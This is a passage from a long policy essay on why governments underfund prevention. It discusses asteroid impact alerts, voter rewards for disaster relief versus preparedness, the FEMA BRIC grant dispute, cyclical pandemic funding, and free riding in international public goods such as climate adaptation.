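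The procedure was first used for asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres across and might hit Earth in December 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent in January 2025, and the notices went out. The estimate reached 3.1 percent on 18 February and became negligible within days.

Astronomers should expect the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then suddenly fall. The first observations leave a wide range of possible paths, and Earth covers only a small part of that range. As new observations narrow the range, Earth covers a larger part of it, so the estimated chance goes up. Then, in most cases, another observation puts Earth outside the range. If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids whose estimated chance reaches 1 percent will miss, and up to a third will also pass 3 percent.

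The written rule was especially useful because a new administration had just taken office. The Space Review reports that NASA had to explain the situation to newly appointed officials. Those officials did not have to decide whether the danger deserved attention, because NASA had settled that question eight years earlier, when no particular asteroid was a concern. Health officials had no such rule during the 1976 swine flu scare.

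But the 1 percent rule only spreads information and brings in more observers; it does not release money for a spacecraft. If the chance of impact had kept rising, governments would have had less than eight years to approve, build and launch a mission. A deflection must also happen well before impact, so that a small change in speed has time to move the asteroid off course. DART took about seven years from its first funding to its collision with Dimorphos. At that pace, a spacecraft sent to deflect 2024 YR4 would have arrived about a year before the asteroid reached Earth, even if governments had funded it on the day of the first notice.

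## Whether voters reward prevention or only relief

Americans rank asteroid monitoring first among NASA's goals, yet presidents and Congress underfunded the search for years. Political scientists explain this kind of neglect by noting that voters can see relief more easily than prevention. After a flood, a household that receives a government cheque knows who sent it and how much it was worth. If a levee holds the flood back, the household notices only the rain and cannot see the damage it was spared. A politician seeking re-election therefore has more to gain from relief than from preparation, even when preparation would save more money.

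### Votes for relief

Healy and Malhotra tested this explanation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using data on American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal disaster spending in each county into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Disasters caused about $16.5 billion a year in property and crop damage.

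The study tested whether the president's party did better in counties where spending had risen in the three years before the election. It compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for anything that affected the whole country in a given election, for disaster damage, and for the party's previous share of the county's vote.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain.

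Healy and Malhotra found that voters responded only to relief paid directly to recipients such as households and farms. Money for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes, even though the debris was easy to see. Voters may therefore reward money paid directly to them rather than relief in general. The researchers could not tell whether voters would also reward preparedness money paid directly to individuals, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money was paid that way.

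Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, so timing did not explain why they rewarded relief but not preparedness. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Preparedness might still have helped a president indirectly, by reducing damage for which voters would have punished the governing party, but Healy and Malhotra found no clear penalty for damage.

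The link between relief and votes may not be entirely causal. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them. The analysis controls for past support, but money may also have gone to counties where support was already growing. Relief also does not always win elections. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

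### How one dollar saves fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. In their data, a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million (1 percent) of spending corresponded to $49.4 million less damage, or $7.37 of damage avoided for each dollar spent.

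That counts only one cycle, and a levee lasts longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection loses value at 6 percent a year and that money could earn 4 percent elsewhere. Over four years, the two rates together divide the value of the benefit by about 1.48. The total over all future cycles is

7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15.

Applying the same arithmetic to the margin of error on the 0.105 figure gives a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate leaves out deaths and injuries, so the full benefit is probably larger.

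Other estimates fall within that range. Aoun Angueira (2026) reports in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* that a 2024 study funded by the US Chamber of Commerce put the saving at $13 per dollar, counting economic losses and clean-up costs as well as damage. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) used a figure of $6 in a letter about federal grants.

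These figures are all averages over projects that governments chose to fund, but whether preparation is proportionate depends on how much damage the next dollar would prevent. Healy and Malhotra expect that dollar to prevent less damage than the average one if officials fund the most urgent projects first. Even a return several times smaller than $15 per dollar would justify a larger budget.

### What people say they want

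Healy and Malhotra concluded from election results that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Later researchers instead asked people directly for their opinions.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. Without further information, the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that the same figure shows strong support, because governments spend a far smaller share on preparation. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received about 6 percent of combined preparedness and relief spending, about an eighth of the share the median respondent gave it.

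Gilens and colleagues' interpretation is better, but the answer is weak evidence for either side because people with no opinion might also divide the money roughly in half.

Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether living through a disaster makes people favour preparation. They found no clear effect, whether they measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by records of injuries and economic damage in the counties where respondents lived. Floods lead some homeowners to buy insurance for a few years, but the study found no clear change in how people wanted to spend public money. Patience had a small effect, with the most patient respondents allocating about $2 million more to preparation than the least patient.

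Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated an average of almost $50 million to preparation, compared with $44 million among other respondents, a modest increase given the size of the potential savings. Respondents who cared less about the environment changed their answers more, perhaps because they had known less about the benefits of preparation.

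In another question, respondents considered a $2 million dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood expected once every ten years. On average, the dam would pay for itself in a year. Most supported it, but more than 30 percent were opposed or indifferent.

Gilens and colleagues found much stronger support for prevention when they asked people to choose between it and relief. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. Sixty-nine percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's March 2026 account of the research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*. Most wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. Some brought up prevention before the researchers mentioned it. The participants were not a random sample of Americans, but this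 is unlikely to explain the result because support was broad across both parties and among people who distrust government.

The team also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures did. In 2006, for example, California's Proposition 1E authorised $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Healy and Malhotra report that 64 percent of voters approved it statewide, as did 67 percent in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not protect anyone there. Supporters had reminded voters of Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before.

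Referendum results are better evidence than survey answers because voters commit real money. But campaigners choose which measures to put on the ballot and may avoid those they expect to lose. Referendum voters also judge the project itself, not the official who funded it. Respondents in the surveys said they would reward candidates for prevention, but those candidates were hypothetical.

### Popular but unrewarded

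Voters who favour prevention can't reward it unless they know about it. Suppose 40 of every 100 voters in a county know about relief payments there, and one in 50 of them switches to the president's party as a result. The party gains 0.8 percentage points, about what Healy and Malhotra found when relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. Now suppose only 5 in 100 know about a new flood wall, and the same fraction of them switch. The party gains 0.1 percentage points, too little for a study like theirs to detect, even though voters value the wall as much as the payments.

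Voters in a presidential election also weigh many issues at once. Someone who strongly prefers prevention to relief may still choose a candidate based on taxes or abortion, and a survey about disasters does not measure how much that preference affects their vote.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. In 2022 Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people what their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. On average, respondents wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report in their summary of the study that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the same research, adds that legislators were more willing to spend on relief.

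These answers probably overstate the demand for prevention, because people can easily ask for six times as much of anything when nobody mentions the cost. The legislators' mistake may matter more, because a politician who thinks voters don't care about a flood wall has little reason to advertise it, and voters can't reward it if they never hear of it.

Project Impact, a federal preparedness programme that sought publicity, gave 57 communities up to $1 million each in the late 1990s and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the governing Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of a 2001 earthquake near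 Seattle, where local preparations had helped to limit the damage.

Publicizing prevention may not be enough to make voters reward it, since they did not reward debris removal, which they could see. Most voters would probably accept more spending on prevention but put little pressure on politicians to provide it. A politician can therefore fund prevention without losing votes, but usually faces no penalty at the polls for neglecting it.

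### The fight over BRIC

Congress tried to give prevention a steadier source of money. In 2018 it authorised the president to set aside money for prevention after each major disaster, equal to 6 percent of the estimated spending on certain relief grants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), which helps states, tribes and local governments pay for projects such as flood walls. A later infrastructure law added $200 million a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2026.

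Over the first four years of the BRIC program, applicants asked for $15.7 billion and FEMA had $4.8 billion to offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). According to GAO, Congress's auditor, FEMA can fund only projects whose expected savings exceed their costs. Some of the rejected applications would surely have failed that test, but if even a fifth of the unfunded $10.9 billion would have passed, FEMA was turning away more than $2 billion of worthwhile work.

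On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective". It said it would return undistributed grant money to the Treasury or to the Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for disaster response. In May the agency told a House committee that it had already made money set aside for BRIC available within that fund.

A group of states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then said that the agency had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, barred the government from spending the programme's money on anything else. On 11 December he ruled that the government had ended the programme in violation of an appropriations law and the constitutional separation of powers.

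FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, so the states went back to court. On 6 March 2026 Stearns gave the agency 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA did so on 25 March, two days before the deadline, and offered $1 billion to cover two fiscal years.

The reopened programme, which took applications until 23 July, had different rules. FEMA stopped paying for planning and technical help and gave priority to large projects that were ready to build, which Aoun Angueira notes could be harder for small communities. But it also gave extra credit to new applicants and poor communities, and limited any one applicant to 15 percent of the money (FEMA, 2026).

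BRIC was slow even before FEMA cancelled it. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) cites a GAO audit, published in October, which found that by March 2025 FEMA had awarded about $2.5 billion in grants but paid out only $62 million. The median application took seven to nine months to review. Critics who called the programme bureaucratic had a point, but cancelling it made the delays worse, because FEMA awarded nothing from April 2025 to March 2026.

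Slow projects also leave prevention money exposed to cancellation. Relief reaches people soon after a disaster, while money for a flood wall can go unspent for years as engineers design the wall and officials review the plans. When FEMA cancelled BRIC, about $3.6 billion of planned work stopped. A representative from Washington state said the cancellation had delayed a flood wall in Aberdeen. Brey (2026), in *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, describes communities rushing to scale back projects they had planned for years.

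Both Republican and Democratic lawmakers objected to the cancellation. The electoral account does not predict this if voters never notice prevention. But FEMA had already selected 1,940 projects, and a mayor notices when the government withdraws a grant, even though nobody can identify the people a future flood wall will save. Promising money to particular places therefore gave prevention some of the political advantage that relief usually has. The objections alone were not enough to restore the programme, which took a court order.

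By November 2026, FEMA was funding projects again, though slowly. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the agency had offered $400 million for projects to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million in grants. The grant total combines recovery with preparation, so it does not show how much went to prevention. The same month, CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* reported that the agency was behind on approving major projects to protect the region from floods, earthquakes, fires and landslides.

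### What the law protected

The law protected money Congress had already provided for prevention by giving the states grounds to sue and Judge Stearns grounds to stop FEMA from spending it on relief. In spring 2026 FEMA's accounts still showed about $5.1 billion available for BRIC. But Stearns did not order FEMA to award any particular grant, and his ruling allows the agency to replace BRIC with a different prevention programme.

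The 2018 law did much less to secure new money. It allows the president to make the 6 percent set-aside but does not require it, although people often describe the set-aside as a guaranteed minimum. FEMA's monthly reports showed no new money set aside for BRIC between March 2025 and April 2026. A guaranteed minimum would require the transfer after every major disaster. Because the money protects people only once it is spent, the law would also need a deadline for awarding the grants.

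The infrastructure law provided its last $200 million for BRIC in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Unless Congress appropriates more, the program will get new money only if a president chooses to set it aside.

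## Why pandemic funding surges after outbreaks and then falls

American flood protection depends partly on money that Congress ties to past disasters. Funding for pandemic preparation depends even more on recent disasters, so it rises after an outbreak and then falls, in a cycle of panic and neglect. *From Crisis to Confidence* (Arora, Bhutani and Ra, 2025) traces this cycle from the 1918 influenza to the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. Each outbreak led governments to set up new institutions or emergency funds, but few of these ever had a predictable income.

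Some of the fall makes sense, because hospitals stop needing extra money once the patients have gone. But the chance of another pandemic hardly changes when an outbreak ends, because a single outbreak only slightly changes a long-run estimate like the one from Glennerster and colleagues. The preparation budget should therefore stay fairly level, perhaps after large initial spending on factories.

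### How the money comes and goes

When an outbreak begins, legislators pass emergency funding. In the United States, Congress usually exempts this money from its limits on regular spending, so nobody has to cut another programme to pay for it. This makes the money easy to approve, but the next regular budget starts from the old level.

A health agency can use a single large sum to buy masks or help build a factory, but not to guarantee long-term jobs. Once the outbreak ends and attention fades, the agency has to pay for storage, replacement and training from its regular budget, where these costs compete with programmes whose users would notice a cut. Drugs expire, factories without orders close or make something else, and trained staff leave. When the next outbreak comes, the agency has to buy much of the same equipment again, just when other governments want it too.

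Developing new medicines adds to the cost of maintaining a stockpile. ASPR (2026), the emergency preparedness agency of the US health department, expects up to thirteen new products to enter the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, by 2029. The agency acknowledges that the stockpile's budget has not kept pace with the cost of what it is supposed to hold. If the budget stays flat, each new product will leave less money to replace antidotes, antibiotics and influenza drugs as they expire.

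### How fast capacity decays

If capacity loses 20 percent of its value each year without upkeep, about half is left after three years, a third after five, and 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) after ten. The rate is only an illustration, and real stockpiles decay less smoothly because respirators bought together expire together.

The table compares three ways of spending $10 billion over ten years if capacity decays at this rate. It shows the capacity available each year, valued in billions of dollars, just after that year's spending.

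| Year | $10 billion at once | $1 billion every year | $3.6 billion at once, then $0.7 billion a year for upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The single surge provides the most capacity in each of the first five years and the least from the sixth year on. Its average over the decade is still the highest, because money spent early is useful for longer.

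Repeating the surge every ten years gives the same long-run average capacity as steady spending, $5 billion worth, but capacity swings between too much and too little. If an adequate response takes $4 billion worth, repeated surges provide it in only five years out of ten, while steady spending provides it every year once capacity has built up. Surges also tend to come after an outbreak has started, too late to help in its first months.

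### From bird flu to COVID-19

In November 2005, with bird flu killing people in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two emergency laws. The government used some of it to buy 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles.

The stockpile released 85 million of these respirators during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Congress voted about $7.7 billion in emergency money that year, but the stockpile never replaced most of the respirators. Its managers had a limited annual budget and gave priority to drugs and vaccines that hospitals had no reason to stock, such as those for anthrax and smallpox. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators.

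Replacing the respirators would not have prevented the shortages of 2020, although people often cite the failure to replace them as the classic case of neglect. Federal officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion respirators in a year of severe pandemic. At that rate, the original stock of 85 million would have lasted nine days. Replacing it would still have helped the worst-hit hospitals in the first weeks.

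Some of the money from the bird flu scare helped pay for a factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina, that grows influenza vaccine in cells instead of eggs. The factory opened in 2009 and still operates because its owner can sell seasonal vaccine every year. Those sales cover upkeep that a government might have stopped paying for.

In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion to fight Ebola, including roughly $1 billion to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks over five years. By April 2016 the Zika virus was spreading and Congress had not approved money to fight it, so the Obama administration moved about $510 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika. In early 2018, as the five-year funding ran out, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prepared to cut its outbreak prevention work from 49 countries to 10. Congress later added regular funding that made the cuts smaller.

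Arora and colleagues report that contributions to the World Health Organization's emergency fund fell by more than 30 percent between 2016 and 2018. By 2019, fewer than 40 percent of countries met the basic requirements of the International Health Regulations, which oblige 196 countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board issued its warning in September 2019, near the low point of this cycle. Governments could not have built much before COVID-19 even if they had responded immediately, but they had more time to act on earlier recommendations. In a follow-up report covered by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Board noted "numerous calls for action" over the previous decade and concluded that none had brought about the necessary changes.

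### The fall after COVID-19

Funding for COVID-19 far exceeded that of any earlier surge, but political support for preparing for the next pandemic faded before the outbreak ended. In March 2022 Congress dropped $15.6 billion for the COVID-19 response from a spending bill. That month President Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided it.

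Research money fell elsewhere too. Investment in developing tests, treatments and vaccines for pandemic threats was still declining in 2024, most steeply for treatments, according to a report described by Cullinan (2026) in *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness*. The report is by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards having these products ready within 100 days of detecting a threat. This decline came before the large cuts of 2025, so a change of government in Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

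The American cuts were nevertheless severe. In May 2025 the health department revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August the department announced that it was winding down 22 more projects worth nearly $500 million (HHS, 2025). All used mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines, which instructs the body's cells to make part of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

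Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. His criticism is partly right, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But protection against severe illness and death, which matters more in a pandemic, was much stronger. Manufacturers can also adapt an mRNA vaccine quickly once they know a new virus's genetic sequence. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, calls the decision to defund this research a dangerous reversal of scientific progress.

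Officials remembered COVID-19 well when they made this decision but drew a different lesson from it, so fading attention does not explain their choice. A large outbreak can create political opposition to the tools that helped end it, and that opposition may outlast the memory of the danger.

The private market has sustained some of the technology. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same health department, approved the first mRNA influenza vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. As at Holly Springs, making a seasonal vaccine may preserve skills and equipment that would be useful in a pandemic.

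### What the American budget now pays for

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Its regular budget rose from about $562 million in fiscal year 2020, before the surge, to $1,050 million in 2026. The stockpile's budget rose from $705 million to $1,000 million. Prices rose by somewhat more than a quarter over that period, so BARDA's budget grew roughly 45 percent in real terms and the stockpile's about 10 percent.

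ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut BARDA's budget to $654 million, reversing most of its gain. About $105 million of the cut is a transfer of salaries to another budget line, so the comparable figure is about $760 million. After inflation, that is close to BARDA's budget before COVID-19.

The request would increase spending on producing drug ingredients in the United States, but it would end $240 million a year in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. It would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, which organises more than 260,000 volunteers for about $6.2 million a year, or about $24 per volunteer. Ending the corps would save little, and rebuilding a network of volunteers during an outbreak would be slow.

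In July 2026 the federal health agencies published an estimate that preparation would require $53.5 billion over the three years from 2027, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. BARDA alone would need $13.7 billion in 2027. The president's request gives it about a tenth of that, even counting a related fund for buying finished products.

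Agencies have a reason to give high estimates of their own needs, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan. The document is therefore not proof that $53.5 billion is the proportionate amount. But the government has published both an expert estimate of the need and a far smaller request, without explaining which risks it has decided to accept.

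### A permanent fund that also pays for emergencies

In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world was investing $4 billion to $5 billion a year in pandemic preparedness and needed to invest $31 billion, including about $10 billion in outside support for poorer countries. That November, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to break the cycle of panic during outbreaks and neglect after them.

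The Pandemic Fund began with $1.4 billion in pledges, against an estimated funding gap of $10.5 billion a year, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Two years later it sought at least $2 billion more. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reports that it had raised $982 million of this after the main pledging event. By March 2026 donors had committed nearly $3 billion in total, less than a third of the estimated gap for a single year. The board's 2026 statement, *Strengthening Global Health Security*, reports that countries have asked for more than six times the money available.

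The fund has awarded $1.4 billion in grants, including $499.6 million for 20 projects in February 2026. It says these grants brought in another $10.1 billion from recipient governments and international partners. That figure probably overstates the fund's effect, because some governments would have spent part of the money anyway.

The fund soon turned to its preparedness money to respond to an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa. The outbreak involved the Bundibugyo type of the virus, which had no vaccine or treatment. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, and within twelve days the fund had approved up to $220.6 million for the response. Up to $175.7 million of this, about 80 percent, would come from preparedness projects already under way, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026).

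Moving the money was probably the right decision, since stopping an outbreak early is very valuable and some of the money would still pay for laboratories and disease monitoring. But the original projects will have less to spend unless donors replace it, so a permanent fund can't end the cycle if it is also the most readily available source of emergency money. The United States similarly used Ebola money against Zika in 2016.

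### An agreement that has not taken effect

The World Health Assembly, in which governments direct the World Health Organization, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot ratify it until they adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

Under the annex, countries where a dangerous virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, which companies need to design tests and vaccines. In return, manufacturers that join the system would make some of their products available to the World Health Organization during a pandemic. The agreement sets a target of 20 percent of production, at least half of it donated.

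*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) explains why talks on the annex missed their May 2026 deadline and were extended by a year. African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories, but they differ over where samples and data should be kept, who may use them, and when a company that uses them starts to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025.

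Poorer countries have good reason to want the terms in writing, because they waited longest for vaccines in the last pandemic. Companies may avoid a system whose obligations they can't predict. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round in November, governments reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

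General statements are much easier to agree on, because a government can vote for one without giving up money, samples or vaccines. In October 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). In a July draft (United Nations, 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*), the leaders described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" and looked forward to a timely end to the talks on the annex.

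### Why the Board finds the world no safer

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board uses 90 indicators, sorted into the risk of outbreaks, the ability to prevent and withstand them, and the damage they do. Its last report, *A World on the Edge* (2026), concentrates on damage. The Board compared six international health emergencies of the past decade, using databases, national reports and published studies to judge whether their effects on health, economies and societies were getting better or worse. It concluded that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging.

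The damage an outbreak does is an imperfect measure of preparation because it depends heavily on the disease. COVID-19 would have done more harm than mpox under almost any policy. Six emergencies are too few to distinguish a trend in preparation from differences between the viruses.

The evidence on vaccine delivery is more convincing. Mpox vaccines took longer to reach affected poor countries than COVID-19 vaccines did, even though a suitable mpox vaccine existed when the outbreak began and scientists had to develop the COVID-19 vaccines from scratch. Mpox was far less deadly, which may explain some of the delay, but the obstacle was clearly not scientific. An independent panel reached a similar conclusion in a late October 2026 report on mpox, calling a health emergency "a sign of failure, not the starting point for outbreak control", as quoted in International Health Policies' *IHP news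 905* (2026).

The Board found that new programmes had improved some aspects of preparation, but that "reforms have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk", as quoted in Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now*. It attributes the growing risk to more travel, environmental damage and conflict between countries. Aid has also fallen to levels last seen in 2009, and the United States has left the World Health Organization, which it had funded more than any other country had.

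### Whether each cycle ends higher than the last

Repeated surges of the same size barely raise the low points between them. In the decay example, a $10 billion surge leaves $1.07 billion worth of capacity after ten years. If the same surge is repeated every ten years, the total remaining at the end of the second cycle is $1.19 billion, and at the end of the third it is $1.20 billion. Further surges add almost nothing to that total. The low points can rise substantially only if the surges grow, the regular budget rises, or some of what the surges buy does not decay.

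Knowledge gained from outbreaks fades slowly. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year partly because they had already studied related coronaviruses after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. GPMB's *Global health security hangs in the balance* (2025) lists the ability to make new vaccines quickly among the recent gains, along with better data analysis and the Pandemic Agreement.

Detection may be improving too. Countries with projects supported by the Pandemic Fund aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more day and complete the first response within another seven. They met all three targets in 52 percent of 31 outbreaks, up from 14 percent in the previous progress report. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier figure covers only a few outbreaks, and some outbreaks may have been easier to spot than others. The fund has also helped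 train more than 140,000 health workers, but they will need salaries after the grants end.

In 2026, the regular American budget for vaccines and stockpiles was still higher than before COVID-19, even after inflation. But international funding is falling. Health aid is likely to be more than 25 percent lower in 2030 than in 2024, according to a projection in *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026). Scientific knowledge and factories with ordinary customers have lasted from one funding cycle to the next much better than staff, supplies and disease monitoring, which need money every year.

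At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives proposed funding pandemic preparation as "biodefence", a part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The executives' companies would gain from the extra spending, but the idea has merit, because governments fund armies even in peacetime. It could also shift money from preparing for natural outbreaks to preparing for deliberate attacks. The American stockpile already serves both purposes, and after 2009 its managers put defences against anthrax and smallpox ahead of respirators.

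## Who pays for climate adaptation when others share the benefit

A country that improves its disease monitoring also protects its neighbours, which pay nothing for it. Economists call this benefit a *public good*, because everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid, and they call leaving others to pay *free riding*. A national government can tax everyone in the country who benefits, but no government can tax all countries, so international public goods depend on what each country chooses to give.

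Suppose a protective measure costs 60 and is worth 20 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 200, but a country that paid for it alone would spend 60 to gain 20. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 6 and end up 14 ahead. A country that refused to pay would end up 20 ahead, as long as the others still funded the measure.

Some countries may pay anyway. If four split the cost, each pays 15 and ends up 5 ahead. None of the four has a reason to drop out, because the other three would then have to pay 20 each for a benefit of 20 and would probably give up. If more than four are paying, any one of them can leave and still expect the measure to go ahead. So four countries will probably pay, and the other six will benefit without paying. Every country would rather be one of the six, so they may spend years arguing over who should pay.

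### Best efforts, weakest links and sums

Free riding harms some public goods more than others. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts them by whether they depend on the single best effort, the weakest link or the sum of everyone's efforts.

Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, and a country will pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* describes a hypothetical asteroid that will hit Earth in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity, and concludes that governments would find the money to deflect it. That seems right for a threat that certain and large. Similarly, the United States would gain from building its share of vaccine factories even if no other country joined in.

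A country has less reason to pay for an asteroid search when other countries share the benefit. By a rough calculation, NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope pays for itself if the average impact does at least $400 billion of damage somewhere in the world. The United States covers about 2 percent of Earth's surface, so if it counted only hits on its own territory, the threshold would be $20 trillion. That count leaves out the harm a large impact elsewhere would do to Americans, but a government that relied on it would leave the search to someone else. Goods of this type can go unfunded for years while the few capable countries wait for each other.

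Containing an outbreak is a weakest-link good, meaning that its success depends on the country that does least. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theory study, points out that if one country relaxes its controls and sets off an outbreak, all the others suffer. Suppose containment is worth 20 to each of ten countries but works only if every one of them spends 6. A country that refuses saves 6 but loses 20, so it has no reason to free ride. Containment fails if one country can't afford its 6, or if the others doubt it will pay and so don't pay either. A richer country could pay both its own share and the poor country's and still gain 8. The theory therefore predicts that weakest-link goods will fail mainly where governments are poorest, and that rich countries will have a selfish reason to help, although each may hope another will do it.

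Free riding does the most damage when the benefit depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as it does with cutting emissions. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 60 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 20. If all ten make the cut, each pays 60 and gains 200. But whatever the others do, a country that skips its cut saves 60 and loses only 20. As before, a group of four might hold together, with each member paying 60 for benefits of 80. The ten countries would then gain 560 in total, after costs, instead of the 1,400 they would gain if all made the cut. *The Corona-Pandemic* notes that theory and experiments had predicted that the burden-sharing approach of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would not work well.

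These examples treat all countries as equal. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of the research, warns that real countries differ in power, money and vulnerability. A very large country may gain enough from its own efforts to act alone, while a very poor one may be unable to act even when it would gain.

### A sea wall protects the people who build it

Free riding explains much less about adaptation than about cutting emissions. A sea wall in Bangladesh protects Bangladeshis, and a country that refuses to build its own gets no protection from it. Countries should therefore pay for their own adaptation whenever it is worth the cost.

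Climate adaptation seems, on average, to return more than it costs. In *Climate adaptation could need $1.2 trillion a year by 2050*, Krishnan, Chockalingam and Johansson (2026), who work with the consultancy McKinsey, put the return at $3 per dollar spent. That is well below the return of about $15 per dollar that Healy and Malhotra estimated for disaster preparedness in the United States. Despite the positive return, Krishnan and colleagues find that barriers hold up $690 billion of the $1.2 trillion a year.

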